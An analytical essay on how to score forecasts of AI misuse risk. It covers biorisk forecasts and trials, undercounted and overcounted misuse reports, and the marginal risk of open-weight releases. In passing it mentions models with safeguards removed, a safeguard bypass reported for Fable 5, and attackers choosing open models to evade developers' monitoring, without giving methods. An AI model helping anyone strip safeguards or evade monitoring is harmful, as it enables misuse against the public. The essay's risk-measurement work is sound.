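The comments under *Propaganda or Science* show how hard it is to pin down who claimed what. One reader was tired of defenders of open models refuting the idea that current systems are a serious biological risk, because "nobody serious is claiming this". Another replied that one of the paper's authors had been asserting that week that Llama 2's release had harmed everyone on Earth. If so, the same person had made a conditional claim in print and an unconditional one in conversation. A scorer should still count the unconditional claim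 and record it separately, under that person's name.

A year later, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the research and judged it to be early, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. That was a fair reason to doubt how well anyone had supported the warning, but it could not show that the warning was wrong, because the warning was about models that didn't exist yet. Four months after the review appeared, one of those models passed a test that other researchers had already included in a forecast.

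### An ability that arrived early

The forecast came from the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people who had done well in tournaments for predicting world events.

The experts estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and their median estimate was 0.3 percent. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had a specified ability. In the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median estimate was 1.5 percent. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory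 problems, which specialists developed with 57 virologists.

Gopal and colleagues left their threshold undefined, but *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo from the Forecasting Research Institute, specifies a test and a score to beat. Its condition is that AI achieves this result in the first quarter of 2026.

The two percentages also suggest how likely the panel thought the ability was. A person's overall estimate has to be an average of her estimates with and without the ability, weighted by how likely she thinks the ability is. If she says 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent with the ability, she can't think the ability is more than 20 percent likely, because 20 percent of 1.5 is already 0.3. This is only a rough guide to the panel's views, since the two medians may come from different people. But it is consistent with what they told the institute about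 timing, which is that most of them didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

OpenAI's o3 model met the condition by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years sooner than most of the panel had expected. The panel was badly wrong about the timing, but nobody can resolve its separate forecast of the harm until 2028 is over.

The fact that o3 passed in April 2025 and not in the first quarter of 2026 is a poor reason to declare the forecast void. The institute described a test performed in that quarter in its summary, and a model that passed in 2025 could have passed again. A better objection is that people have more time to misuse an ability before 2028 if it arrives early, so the experts might have given a slightly higher figure had they known it would.

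The median expert's forecast of 0.3 percent no longer applies once the condition comes true. Anyone who quotes that panel today should use 1.5 percent, unless the experts have since changed their minds for other reasons. A year without such an epidemic would be 98.5 percent likely on the higher estimate and 99.7 percent likely on the lower one, so a 2028 without one will hardly help anyone choose between them.

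### Where the weights came in

o3 was a hosted model, and the virology scenario did not require anyone to release weights. By itself, then, the result fulfilled only half of the kind of warning that Gopal and colleagues gave. Open-weight models usually follow closed ones within months, so the other half has probably come true since, if the virology test is the measure.

The institute did ask about weights in a question on safeguards. It told the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus in a laboratory. Their median estimate of the annual risk was then 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent, close to their initial estimate, with a set of protective measures in place.

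The Forecasting Research Institute's list of key findings gives two of these measures. AI companies would make it harder for users to talk a model out of its safeguards, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Further down, the institute adds that governments would also require developers to keep the weights of the most advanced models private. Someone who reads only the key findings could conclude that better safeguards and screening would remove most of the risk even if developers published their weights, but the experts weren't asked about that case. They judged the measures as a package, so we can't tell from their answer how much of the reduction they credited to keeping weights private.

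### A second test with a different result

A high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't prove that a model can help a beginner in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site tested this directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making viruses, including three central ones. One group had internet access, and the other had internet access plus several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

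*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 6.6 percent of participants with only internet access completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of those who also had the models. That is about five people in the first group and four in the second. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it found no sign of a large one.

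Before seeing the results, 77 forecasters had predicted 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the group with models. The virologists among them were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent. So AI passed the virology test sooner than experts had expected, and then a different set of experts overestimated how much AI would help a novice in the lab. The two results support opposite conclusions about whether experts are complacent or alarmist.

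This panel also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Although o3 had passed the virology test months before, the median was only 0.3 percent. If forecasters generally believed that passing the test made an epidemic five times as likely, the median should have been closer to 1.5 percent. The panel's members were not the people who gave the fivefold estimate, and some may not have known about o3. But people may also be more impressed by a hypothetical test result than by a real one after which nothing much seems to change.

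Of the 65 respondents who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. They also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If a quarter of the novices with models succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without, the median forecast of an outbreak would be 0.7 percent. This condition was a trial result, which is closer to the danger than an exam result is.

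### From a test to a harm

Even a trial tests only some of the steps that lead to an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate the remaining steps. The condition he set in advance was that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a laboratory and produces attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. He then multiplied estimates of how many people would have the skills, how many of them would try, and how often an attempt would lead to an epidemic.

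On his figures, AI of this kind would multiply the number of people capable of an attack by about eleven. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The probability rises less than the number of capable people because he assumes that the newly capable are, on average, less likely to try. No test of a model can check that assumption, because it concerns people's intentions.

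His uncertainty is larger than the effect he estimates. His range for the risk is 0.02 to 1.4 percent without such AI and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. The top of the first range is above his central estimate for the risk with such AI. Eleven reviewers gave similar central estimates with similarly wide ranges.

Before deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It did worse than o3 in both fields. It might have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not advance much on them. OpenAI cites these results among its reasons for the release.

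OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss is a sensible way to check a condition before a release, when the developer can still change its mind. It is far better than testing a model with its safeguards on, since outsiders can remove them. But the researchers measured only what the model could do, while the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it and what else stops them. The measurements could therefore be correct even if a terrorist used gpt-oss successfully next year, or too low even if nobody ever misused it. Somebody could also later find a better way of training the model than OpenAI did, which would mean that OpenAI had underestimated the worst case.

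The comparison with o3 also shows how much the assessment of a model depends on the choice of threshold. By April 2025, o3 had met the condition that led the institute's experts to raise their estimate to 1.5 percent, yet OpenAI placed it below "High", the level in its own safety rules that marks serious biological risk. In 2025, a person could therefore have cited a published standard to say either that AI had reached the dangerous ability or that it hadn't. A score below o3's also doesn't settle whether gpt-oss could have met the institute's condition, since o3 may have scored higher than the condition required.

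### Forecasts for two different futures

A forecaster can avoid having her forecast declared void by making one for each possible future. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It described a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts then predicted the losses from cybercrime that people would report to the FBI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians:

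| Year of losses | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The 2031 forecast is 52 percent higher under rapid AI progress. That difference is the most interesting part of the forecast, but nobody will be able to check it directly. The FBI will publish only one total for 2031, reflecting the AI progress that actually happened, so the forecast for the other scenario can't be scored.

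Suppose that AI progress is rapid and the total is $60 billion. The panel's estimate of $70 billion for rapid progress was then $10 billion too high. Its estimate of $46 billion for slow progress may also be wrong, and it can't be checked because slow progress didn't happen. Subtracting that estimate from the actual total therefore doesn't establish that rapid progress cost victims $14 billion.

The past trend can also mislead anyone scoring the forecast. Reported losses grew from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27 percent a year. At that pace they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The panel's medians are lower than this in both scenarios, though the experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more under rapid progress. If losses reach $87 billion, many people will blame rapid AI progress, even though the earlier trend would have produced the same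 total.

The forecasts for early years can't be scored early, either. The 2026 total will be available long before the scenarios diverge permanently in 2030. A total of $31 billion would match the rapid forecast exactly, but it would count as a hit only if AI progress went on to be rapid. Someone also has to decide which scenario came about. If AI in 2030 surpasses every mathematician but can't repair a sink, neither description fits, and a strict judge would have to void both columns of forecasts.

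A scenario forecast is therefore a useful record of what the experts believed, but it doesn't measure what AI does. If the rapid scenario comes about and the panel's forecasts for it prove accurate on many subjects, not just one cybercrime total, people will have some reason to trust the panel's judgement about the slow scenario too.

### The threshold that keeps moving

A serious objection to conditional warnings is that each time a model turns out to be harmless, the people who gave the warning can say they meant the next one. In the discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn made a similar accusation against supporters of restrictions, saying that their factual claims were about models "potentially indefinitely far in the future", while the policies they wanted were to start now or soon. 1a3orn wanted them to explain what evidence would show that language models do not add to the risk.

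This complaint is valid for the 2023 paper. Gopal and colleagues never defined the ability, so nobody can say even now whether their condition has been met. It had been met by April 2025 if the virology test is the standard, but in Active Site's trial, that summer's models gave novices no measurable help. Because there will always be future models, "Future models will" is compatible with both results and with almost any other outcome.

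The complaint does not apply to a forecaster who names the test, the score and the date beforehand, and who gives a separate probability for the condition. Her forecast about the condition can always be scored, even if her forecast about harm is void. If she gives a 90 percent chance every year that models will pass the test within twelve months, and after five years none has, her record is terrible even though none of her warnings about harm could be scored.

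The institute's panels show that this can work in practice. AI improved faster on the virology test than the first panel forecast, so fixed thresholds can reveal when people were too relaxed as well as when they raised false alarms. The second panel's forecast can be checked if somebody repeats the laboratory trial. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster expects 7 percent of the novices given models to succeed in a repeat using 2026 models, and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat.

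Forecasters can have good reasons to move a threshold. If models pass a test and still can't help anyone in a laboratory, the test was a poor choice and forecasters should find a better one. To do this honestly, they should resolve the old forecast on its original terms and then publish the new threshold before looking at the next model's results. They shouldn't dismiss a test as meaningless just after a model has passed or failed it.

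Scoring a prediction by its original terms sometimes excludes an event that seems to fit it. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US issued an order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Many people would call that a government restricting a model, but the institute did not count it because Anthropic had already released both models.

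Gopal and colleagues proposed that developers who publish weights be liable for any catastrophe that followed and carry insurance against it, with premiums that rose with a model's biological abilities. To set those premiums, an insurer would need a test for the abilities and a probability of harm for models that pass, which is more precise than a warning that future models will be dangerous.

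## Counting misuse that is hidden or reported late

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. People can cite this finding as evidence that the original warning was a false alarm, but OpenAI also admitted that it "cannot be aware of all threats" and gave no estimate of how much misuse it would have noticed.

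The lack of reports that anyone misused GPT-2 could mean that nobody did, or that nobody found out. To judge how strong this evidence is, a scorer has to estimate how many incidents could have happened without anyone reporting one.

### What zero reports can rule out

An incident reaches the public record in several steps. Somebody detects it, for example by noticing a spam campaign. Somebody attributes it, by establishing that the culprits used AI or a particular model. Then somebody publishes the finding, often after a long reporting delay. The number of reports to expect is therefore:

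expected reports = incidents × chance of detection × chance of attribution × share reported so far

Suppose criminals misuse a model 100 times. If investigators detect a quarter of the incidents and can attribute a fifth of those, there should be about five reports once all the findings are public.

The number of reports will vary by chance. If incidents come to light independently of one another, the chance of seeing no reports is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of reports. That chance is 37 percent when one report is expected and 5 percent when three are. If no reports appear, the 95 percent upper bound on the expected number is therefore three, since with any higher number the chance of seeing none would have been below 5 percent. If 5 percent of incidents are detectable and attributable, three expected reports correspond to 60 incidents.

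Delay in reporting raises the bound further. Suppose that people misused GPT-2 at an even rate over the nine months from February to November 2019, and that an incident takes a year on average to become public. Suppose also that the delay is exponential, so an unreported incident has the same chance of surfacing each month, however old it is. By November, an incident from February has had nine months to surface, but one from late October has had only days. The share of all incidents reported by then is 1 − (12/9) × (1 − e^(−9/12)), or about 30 percent. Dividing the bound of 60 by 0.3 raises it to 200.

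The 5 percent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that someone detects and attributes an incident | Upper bound with no delay | Upper bound with the delay above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 300 incidents | 1,000 incidents |
| 5 percent | 60 | 200 |
| 20 percent | 15 | 50 |
| 50 percent | 6 | 20 |

None of these figures is an estimate of what happened. An absence of reports is more likely if there were no incidents than if there were 200. But under the 5 percent assumption, even 20 incidents would have had about a three in four chance of producing no reports by November, so the absence of reports does little to distinguish 20 incidents from none.

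The lack of reports is better evidence about large campaigns, which are easier to notice. If someone had an even chance of detecting and attributing a campaign of a million GPT-2 emails, the lack of reports is compatible with no more than about 20 such campaigns. This is somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's stated worry in February 2019 was misuse "at scale", but it is less reassuring than the phrase "no strong evidence" may sound to a casual reader.

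The calculation also assumes that misuse happened at an even rate, which it probably didn't, because OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. If all the incidents happened in the last three months, only about 12 percent would have surfaced by November, and the bound would be about 520. Incidents also may not come to light independently, as the calculation assumes. If each gang carries out ten attacks and investigators find either all of them or none, the bound of 200 applies to gangs, and the bound on attacks is 2,000. Finally, the calculation assumes that there are no false reports, which is reasonable when there are no reports at all but not when there are thousands.

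### Why attribution was unlikely

Someone who received a suspicious email in 2019 had little chance of proving that GPT-2 had written it. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working detection system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, and found that fine-tuning a model made its text harder to detect. By November, OpenAI's own detector could recognise about 95 percent of the text that the full model produced.

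Such high accuracy is necessary because most text is not written by a model. If GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of a website's million posts, a detector that caught 95 percent of GPT-2's posts and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others would flag 950 posts correctly and almost 50,000 incorrectly. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about half would be, and at 99.99 percent, about nine in ten.

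Even a perfect detector of machine-written text might not have shown which model wrote a text. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, and text from a close copy would look much the same as text from the original. So showing that criminals used GPT-2 is harder than showing that they used AI, and showing that they used the copy OpenAI released is harder still. Researchers still face this problem with open-weight models, since investigators have no logs from private copies.

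### What developers can and can't see

Attribution is much easier with a hosted model because the developer can look at what its customers typed. Several developers now publish what they find. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and attempted cyberattacks. The public therefore learned about some of them up to nine months after Anthropic had stopped them, and longer after they began.

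These case studies can show that a kind of misuse exists, but they are a poor basis for counting it. According to an Associated Press story carried by the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic said its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. A network is a group of accounts working together, so that figure doesn't measure the number of attacks or victims.

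Anthropic has also published a study of a larger sample, 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic describes them as "just a subset" of its bans in that period, chosen because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, highlights Anthropic's finding that 67.3 percent of these accounts, or about 560, used AI to write malware. The share among all criminal hackers who use AI could be lower, because someone who builds malware probably leaves more technical detail behind than someone who asks for help with an email, and so is more likely to be included in the sample.

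Mishcon de Reya also reports that the use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6 percent, and suggests that attackers have moved on to more serious work. That is possible, but they may also have moved their phishing to a cheaper model that nobody monitors. The firm warns that Anthropic can see only how its own models are used, and that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid its monitoring.

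Developers' counts of misuse can fall while misuse grows if criminals move to open-weight models that no developer monitors. Suppose criminals carry out 100 operations in one year, all with hosted models, and developers catch 30 percent of them. The next year there are 160 operations, but half use open-weight models. Developers still catch 30 percent of the operations on hosted models, so their count falls from 30 to 24, a drop of 20 percent, while misuse rises by 60 percent.

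Combining several developers' reports doesn't fully solve the problem. In the 2026 edition of its report, OpenAI notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Two companies can then each report part of the same operation, and a scorer who adds up their cases will count it twice.

### Counts from the press and from victims

Public databases of AI incidents cover all models, open or hosted, but they rely mostly on news coverage. Once a type of crime becomes routine, such as scams with cloned voices, journalists rarely report on it, so these databases can miss most cases.

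The databases also define incidents more broadly than most people define misuse. For example, the OECD's incident monitor lists *RIZAP Employee Uploads Sensitive Customer Data to External AI Service* (2026), in which an employee of a Japanese fitness company uploaded the data by mistake. According to the monitor's AI-written explanation, this was an AI incident because it broke data protection duties. That is reasonable under the OECD's definition, but nobody attacked anyone, so a person scoring a forecast about criminals would have to remove the entry by hand.

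Counts based on victims' complaints don't depend on journalists. The FBI collects these complaints every year, in the same statistics that forecasters used for their predictions of cybercrime losses, and for 2025 it separated out for the first time those that mention AI. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (about 2 percent) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses (about 4 percent).

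The FBI thinks these figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims of a well-written phishing email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and they have no way to tell which model. But some complaints may mention AI only because a swindler promised profits from "AI trading software", and that swindler may not have used any AI. PPC Land accurately describes the losses as coming from schemes "referencing AI". iTnews calls the investment scams among them "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but a mention of AI in a complaint doesn't confirm that AI was used.

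There is also no earlier year to compare with. If the number doubles in 2026, part of the increase may come from victims who have heard about AI fraud and now think to mention it.

### 830 breaches in 16 days

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. According to the commission's table in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"), there were 166 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October 2026. The daily rate in October was about five times September's.

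Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) opens by calling many of the attacks "powered by AI tools", but later says only that many breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using such tools. The government's National Cybersecurity Office was also cautious, warning businesses on 5 November that attackers were very possibly using AI to find and break into their targets. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 points out in *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起、低リスクの弱点も組み合わせ侵入か* (2026) that the warning gave no case counts for any method of attack. The office blamed the breaches it had confirmed on basic failings, such as badly configured websites and outdated software.

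Anywhere from a handful to nearly all of these 830 breaches could have involved AI. No one has published evidence that would narrow that range or identify any model involved.

The 830 is a count of reports, and one attack can lead to several. A company and the contractor holding its data may both report the same breach, and an attack on one cloud provider can hit many of its customers. In an extreme case, one ransomware attack on MKSystem, a supplier of personnel software, led to 2,745 reports, according to the commission's *FY2024 Annual Report Summary*. That is more than the commission received about all unauthorised access between April and mid-October 2026.

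The table also leaves some breaches out. Banks and telecoms companies report to other ministries, and government bodies aren't included.

The timing of the surge is harder to interpret because the commission files each report under the month it arrived, not the month of the attack. After a series of large leaks, the commission and the cybersecurity office issued public warnings on 7 and 9 October, according to 日本時事新聞. Those warnings probably led some companies to check their systems and find intruders who had got in earlier. Attacks very likely did increase, but a fivefold jump in reports doesn't show that they increased fivefold. The same caution applies to South Korea, where reports of leaked personal data had passed twice the 2025 total by late November, according to 유 (2026), in *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어*.

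### A million reports from one company

One instructive overcount comes from the CyberTipline, which the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs to receive reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the number of reports linked to generative AI as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the problem grew more than twentyfold from 2024 to 2025.

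Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning its AI training data, much of it from the public web, for copies of known abuse images. These were old pictures of real victims, and Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its scanner to flag anything remotely similar to a known image, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives".

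Companies that report to the CyberTipline can tick a box labelled "Generative AI", and they tick it for very different reasons. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, describes the mistake this led to in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, written in January 2026. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of that year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports. Journalists repeated the story for six months, and the press release for a Senate bill cited it, until Bloomberg's reporters asked Amazon what the reports were.

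One company could distort the total this much because only about 300 companies report. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that five of them made more than three-quarters of that year's 21.3 million reports on all subjects, while victims sent 5,700. The total therefore depends mainly on how hard a few large companies look.

The number that remains depends on what a scorer wants to count:

| What the scorer counts | Reports in 2025 |
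|---|---|
| Any link to generative AI | 1.5 million |
| The same, without Amazon's scans | about 330,000 |
| Users possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material | more than 182,000 |
| Users confirmed as making or possessing it | more than 7,000 |

The second figure is the sum of NCMEC's categories. It includes 133,000 reports with too little information to show what role AI played, and 12,000 about training data at other companies.

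Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. That looks too strong given the full-year figures, which came out two months later. Excluding Amazon's scans, AI-related reports rose roughly fivefold, from at most 67,000 to about 330,000. Amazon's AI division made 30,759 reports in 2024, and if all of them had the AI box ticked, everyone else's reports rose about ninefold. A scorer who excludes the suspect reports from one year must also exclude them from the other.

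Some of this growth may again come from more scanning and better labelling. But companies also label far too few files as AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had labelled only about 11,000 that way, equal to 7 percent of that number. The number of AI-related reports in the same records, however, was far too high as a measure of AI-generated images.

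A change in the law can raise the number of reports as much as Amazon's scanner did. In 2024 the US passed the REPORT Act, which obliged online platforms to report child sex trafficking. Platforms made 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase directly to the Act and calls the new figure more realistic. Here the old number was much too low, rather than the new one being inflated, so comparing the two years shows almost nothing about whether trafficking got worse.

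### How to correct the counts

The easiest correction is to wait. Under the assumptions used for GPT-2, a scorer who checked again in November 2020 and still found no reports of misuse from the original nine months could lower the upper bound from 200 incidents to about 80. After another year without such reports, the bound would be 66. It would never fall below 60, because some incidents are never detected or attributed, however long the scorer waits.

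How long to wait for reports of misuse depends on the source. Breach notifications in Japan arrive within days of discovery, while a developer's case study may take most of a year and a criminal trial several years. Insurers face the same problem because they must set aside money for accidents that customers haven't reported yet. They record the dates of both the accident and the claim, and learn from past years how many claims usually arrive late. Keepers of AI incident records could do the same if they recorded when each incident happened and when it was reported.

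Surveys can help count incidents that victims never report to the authorities. Suppose researchers ask 5,000 randomly chosen firms about ransomware and find that 50 were attacked in the past year, of which ten told the police. The researchers would then multiply the police figures by about five to estimate the total, although with so few cases the right factor could be anywhere from three to nine. A survey can't show whether the attackers used AI, because the victims seldom know.

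That requires examining individual cases. Investigating all 830 Japanese reports would be very expensive, but investigating 100 chosen at random might be manageable. If investigators found signs of AI use in 30 of them, the number with such signs among all 830 would probably be between 180 and 330. This would still be a minimum for the number that involved AI, since an attacker who uses AI carefully may leave the same traces as one who doesn't use it at all.

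An audit also exposes irrelevant reports quickly. A random sample of 100 of NCMEC's AI-related reports, drawn in July 2025, would have included nearly 80 from Amazon. But the auditor would have had to ask Amazon what those reports were about. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they contained neither the image nor the digital fingerprint that would identify it, and that NCMEC itself had learned about the false positives only a week before.

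After these corrections, a scorer will usually have a range, and should publish it with the assumptions behind it. For GPT-2, the entry for November 2019 would be "between zero and about 200 incidents, if 5 percent were detectable and attributable and reports took a year on average". A forecast of fewer than 500 incidents would resolve as true. A forecast of fewer than 50 could not be resolved, and a scorer who marked it correct because no one had reported any misuse would be treating a lack of reports as evidence that little misuse occurred.

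## Estimating what would have happened without the release

Suppose a scorer learned that spammers used GPT-2 in exactly 120 campaigns in 2020. She still wouldn't know how many of those campaigns happened because OpenAI published the model. Without the release, some of the spammers would have used other software or written the messages themselves, and others wouldn't have bothered.

The effect of a release is the difference between two outcomes:

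effect = harm with the release − harm without it

The harm caused by a release is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would occur without it. Evaluators can observe only one of these, so they have to estimate the other. After a release, they estimate how much harm would have occurred anyway. If the developer withholds the model, they estimate how much harm would have followed a release. The same calculation applies to benefits.

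### Four answers for one release

"Without the release" can mean several scenarios. In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an open-weight model, and criminals then carry out 30 attacks of a certain kind each month for two years, 720 in all.

| World without the release | Attacks a month | Total over two years | Effect of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 10 | 240 | 480 more attacks |
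| Only older tools and models | 18 | 432 | 288 |
| The same model, but hosted and with safeguards | 24 | 576 | 144 |
| The hosted model, then a rival's equally good open-weight model after six months | 24, then 30 | 684 | 36 |

All four effects are correct. A critic could say that the release caused 480 attacks and the developer could say 36, even though they agree on every fact. The comparison with a world without AI makes sense for judging whether AI as a whole has done more harm than good. But a developer deciding whether to release one model can't remove the others, so a fair judgement of that decision has to account for the tools and rival releases that would have existed anyway.

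When a rival would soon have published something similar, a release mainly makes harm happen sooner. Its effect is the number of extra attacks a month multiplied by the months until the rival's release. Here, six extra attacks a month for six months makes 36, whether the scorer counts for two years or ten. If a developer published the weights of a leading closed model, AISI's estimate of a four to seven month capability lag would imply 24 to 42 extra attacks at six a month. Clark thinks nobody could have held back models like GPT-2 for long, because training them was getting cheaper so fast.

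How much a delay helps depends on what defenders do during it. Suppose the extra attacks continue only until defenders have repaired the flaws the model can find, and that this takes a year from its release. There will be 72 extra attacks whether the model comes out now or in six months, so waiting only postpones them. But if defenders know what is coming and finish half the repairs during the six months, only 36 of those attacks happen. Anthropic hoped defenders would use the time this way when its Project Glasswing gave selected partners early access to Mythos.

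People in a dispute tend to choose the comparison that helps them. When the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that used the method to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. By that comparison, Fable added almost nothing. That argument is fair for the flaws in the demonstration, but someone using the same method might have found others that weaker models miss.

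### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who defined marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, also set out six steps for assessing it. One of the cases they work through is the use of open-weight models to turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent:

1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. They are mostly individuals or online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
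2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with simpler AI.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across several platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Open-weight models need much less skill than Photoshop once somebody has fine-tuned them to depict a particular person, and many run on a phone. Several real victims had already come forward or appeared in news reports.
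5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Nobody can recall the models, though websites could stop distributing versions made for this purpose.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, even if future models have reliable safeguards, people can go on misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models posed a considerable marginal risk here, but a low one in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had automatic tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which an attacker had succeeded with an open-weight model.

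Kapoor and colleagues made their judgement about software flaws in February 2024, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By August 2026, Epoch AI's researchers could use GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on Firefox users. Because Kapoor and colleagues had written down their assumption, readers can see which part of the reasoning needs checking again.

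They also applied the six steps to one earlier study of each of seven kinds of misuse. The table shows how they rated the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk:

| Kind of misuse | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | None | Whether the emails would get past existing filters |
| Malware | None | Any comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Whether it would influence anyone, and what it costs to spread |
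| Biological weapons | None | Any comparison with information already online |
| Scams with cloned voices | Partial | More than a brief comparison with other technology |
| Sexual images of real people | Partial | A comparison with Photoshop or closed models |
| Sexual images of children | Full | |

The study of child abuse images did well partly because its researchers had measured the starting point. They found that less than 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. Someone who repeats the count later can see how much has changed.

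For four of the seven kinds of misuse in this table, the correct conclusion from the studies was that nobody had measured the marginal risk. Readers can easily mistake "no evidence of marginal risk" for "no marginal risk", especially as many people take "marginal" to mean "small". Even Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for software flaws rested partly on not knowing of any successful attack, which is weak evidence when most misuse is never publicly reported.

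What to do in the meantime depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers can't take back released weights, so if they wait for proof of harm, it may come too late. But if they had to disprove every harm anyone could imagine, they could never publish anything. The six-step framework from Kapoor and colleagues doesn't settle this. They say it doesn't weigh risks against benefits, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also describe the economic benefits of open-weight models as largely undocumented, so dismissing a risk for lack of evidence would, by the same standard, mean dismissing those benefits too.

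### Before and after, with and without

The simplest way to estimate what would have happened without a release is to assume that things would have stayed as they were before it, but they rarely do. For example, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were already rising fast, so comparing the year before almost any release with the year after would show an increase.

A comparison group helps separate a release's effect from the existing trend. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) follows Microsoft engineers who were using one of two AI coding tools in the week of 5 January 2026. The researchers had daily figures for completed code changes for the 461 days before that week and the 115 days from its start. To estimate what the adopters would have produced without AI, they used the same figures for engineers who hadn't adopted the tools. The adopters produced more than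 the estimate, and the gain lasted through April.

The weak point is that engineers generally choose whether to use such a tool. Someone about to start a big project has a good reason to try one that week, but would have written more code even without it.

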